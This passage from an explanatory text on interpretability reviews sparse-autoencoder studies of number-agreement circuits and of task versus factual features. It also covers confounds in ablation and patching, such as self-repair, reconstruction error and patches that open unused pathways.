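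Solinsky and Pakhomov built on this work and used some of the same test sentences. They trained separate dictionaries on the embeddings, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs of Pythia-70M, so they knew which of these each feature came from. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, as in "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs, because a single pair such as "is" and "are" would mix number with other properties of those verbs.

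To measure a connection, they gave a cause feature $c$ in the plural sentence the value it has in the singular one, and recorded how far an effect feature $e$ moved:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{e_{\text{patched}} - e_{\text{plural}}}{e_{\text{singular}} - e_{\text{plural}}}$$

A strength of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means $e$ took its full singular value. The same formula works for the verb preference.

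The features that detect number are in the embeddings and the first feed-forward layer. Some embedding features are specialised. One is strongest on plural words for people, and another on plural words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". Features 47, 134 and 829 of the first feed-forward layer also mark plural nouns. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward layers of a block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the token's embedding, and its number features must be computed from the noun alone.

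Attention carries the information to the verb by two routes. On the direct route, the last attention layer reads from the noun and activates features such as 966, which promotes plural verbs. Setting feature 134 to its singular value at the noun moved feature 966 an average of 75% of the way to its own singular value.

The other route goes through the token just after the noun, where two features of the third attention layer compete, one for singular and one for plural subjects. They control feature 429 of the fifth attention layer, which also promotes plural verbs. In longer sentences with a plural subject, feature 429 is active on every token of the clause that follows the noun, even where it is unhelpful. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but feature 429 makes a plural verb more likely. Removing the feature shifted the model's predictions towards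 singular verbs. Because this corrects a particular kind of interference, it is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

When the verb's subject is the last word of the prompt, as in this example, the information doesn't have to move. The model also uses verb features in the fifth feed-forward layer that it doesn't use for the other sentences. Both layer types therefore contain features that promote singular or plural verbs, and the subject's position partly determines which ones the model uses. This is evidence against a simple division in which feed-forward layers store the properties of nouns and attention layers store agreement.

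Solinsky and Pakhomov also found redundant features, but both features in each pair they name are in the same layer. Features 134 and 829 of the first feed-forward layer have nearly the same effects on later features, and features 966 and 993 of the last attention layer are consistently active together. They suspect that the dictionaries split what should have been one feature.

They found a similar preference for marking plurals rather than singulars in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but for those models they report results only for features of the embeddings. The replication therefore doesn't show that attention and feed-forward layers divide the work in the same way.

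### Copying and facts in the same dictionary

Number is a property of words, so these circuits don't show whether facts and relations between positions have separate features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared features for operations on the prompt with features for stored facts. They used three kinds of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. All were trained on the residual stream after layer 12, so their features could have come from either layer type.

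The tasks for testing operations on the prompt included copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the text, applying rules about invented categories, and translating text, which also needs stored knowledge. Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and across nearly all its prompt formats, which left 4 to 78 features per task in each dictionary. For facts, they looked for features that could change the country the model assigns to a city without changing attributes such as the city's language. This gave 2,828 to 12,900 features, depending on the dictionary.

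None of the features the tasks selected were in any factual set. In the dictionary with the largest factual set, that set covers about 20% of all features, and the tasks selected roughly a hundred features. A random hundred would include about 20 factual ones, so the complete separation is unlikely to be chance.

The selection methods may partly explain this result, though. If a feature is about equally active in every prompt, swapping its activation between the Paris and Tokyo prompts changes almost nothing in the factual test. Hoang and colleagues say their result applies to the selected features and doesn't mean the whole dictionary divides neatly into two kinds.

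Ablation confirmed that the model uses the task features. In one dictionary, removing nine of them lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that attaches labels to words. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. But removing the five copying features in another dictionary lowered accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

They also removed individual features in many different contexts and compared how the logits changed. Of the 239 task features they counted across the three dictionaries, only three changed the logits in a consistent direction. A feature can have a stable role without always promoting the same words. For example, one that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different tokens. Factual features more often had effects confined to a few directions, but they too rarely had a single consistent direction.

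Finding both kinds of feature in one residual-stream dictionary shows that the stream carries both at that depth, but not which layers wrote them. Finding both in a dictionary trained only on attention outputs would be evidence against the content claim. Gemma Scope already has attention and feed-forward dictionaries for this model, so researchers could run the same tests on each.

### When other layers compensate

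An ablation can hide part of what the removed component did, because the remaining layers respond to its removal before the model's behaviour is measured. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another attention layer could make up for it. It also reports that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage.

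Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later feed-forward neuron subtracts 0.5 in response. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found evidence for this mechanism in the last feed-forward layer, where removing a head changed the contributions of certain neurons. In one model, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for around half of the total change, so many others must have changed by smaller amounts.

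It is risky to rank the layer types by how much damage their removal causes. Later layers can compensate for a missing attention layer, but no layer comes after the last feed-forward layer to compensate for its loss, so ablation could understate attention's contribution relative to that layer's. A fairer comparison would also measure each component's direct contribution to the logits and use layers at similar depths.

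### Effects hidden in the reconstruction error

Reconstruction error can also distort the measured effect of removing a dictionary feature. A dictionary never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so the activation $x$ is the sum of the reconstruction $\hat x$ and an error $r$. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5.0 with the original activation, 4.2 with the reconstruction, and 4.0 with the reconstruction after we remove a feature. If we compared 4.0 with 5.0, we would conclude that the feature contributes 1.0, but 0.8 of that comes from leaving out $r$.

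Hoang and colleagues avoid this mistake in two ways. When they study individual features, they compare the reconstruction with and without the feature. When they measure task accuracy, they add the error $r$ back after removing the features. However, $r$ may contain some of the information they are trying to remove, so a correct answer after the removal doesn't show that the features are irrelevant.

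A comparison between layer types could be distorted if one dictionary is less accurate than the other. Suppose both layers represent plural number, but the attention dictionary captures it and the feed-forward dictionary leaves it in the reconstruction error. Only attention would then seem to have a plural feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionaries explain 80% to 90% of the variance at most sites, so the unexplained part could contain features like this. Patching the error as well as the features would help check for this problem.

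### Patches that open an unused pathway

Patching a single direction can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction. Take a small network whose input $x$ is either 1 or −1. Its three neurons have the activations $(x, x, 0)$, and its output is the first activation plus twice the third, so the output equals $x$. The network uses the first neuron. The second doesn't affect the output, and the third is never active.

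Suppose we run the network with $x = 1$ and patch the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ with its value from the run with $x = -1$. The activations change from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 0, -1)$, and the output becomes $1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$. Patching the first neuron would give the same output, but we left that neuron alone. The patch activated the silent neuron using information from the unread one.

Researchers found something similar in the John and Mary example, in a feed-forward layer between the attention heads known to do the task. They used optimisation to find a direction that would change which name the model chose. Patching this direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 1.3 logits, while patching the whole layer raised it by about 0.4. They even found such a direction in a feed-forward layer with random weights.

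Feed-forward layers may be especially prone to this illusion. They usually have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so some patterns of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. They can also write in almost any direction that later attention heads read. Researchers searching for directions with causal effects could therefore attribute attention's effects to feed-forward layers.

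Patching whole outputs, as Busigin and Pinter did, avoids the risk of choosing a misleading direction. It can still produce states that never occur in practice, such as a residual stream containing the embedding of "od" and the feed-forward output for "lder".
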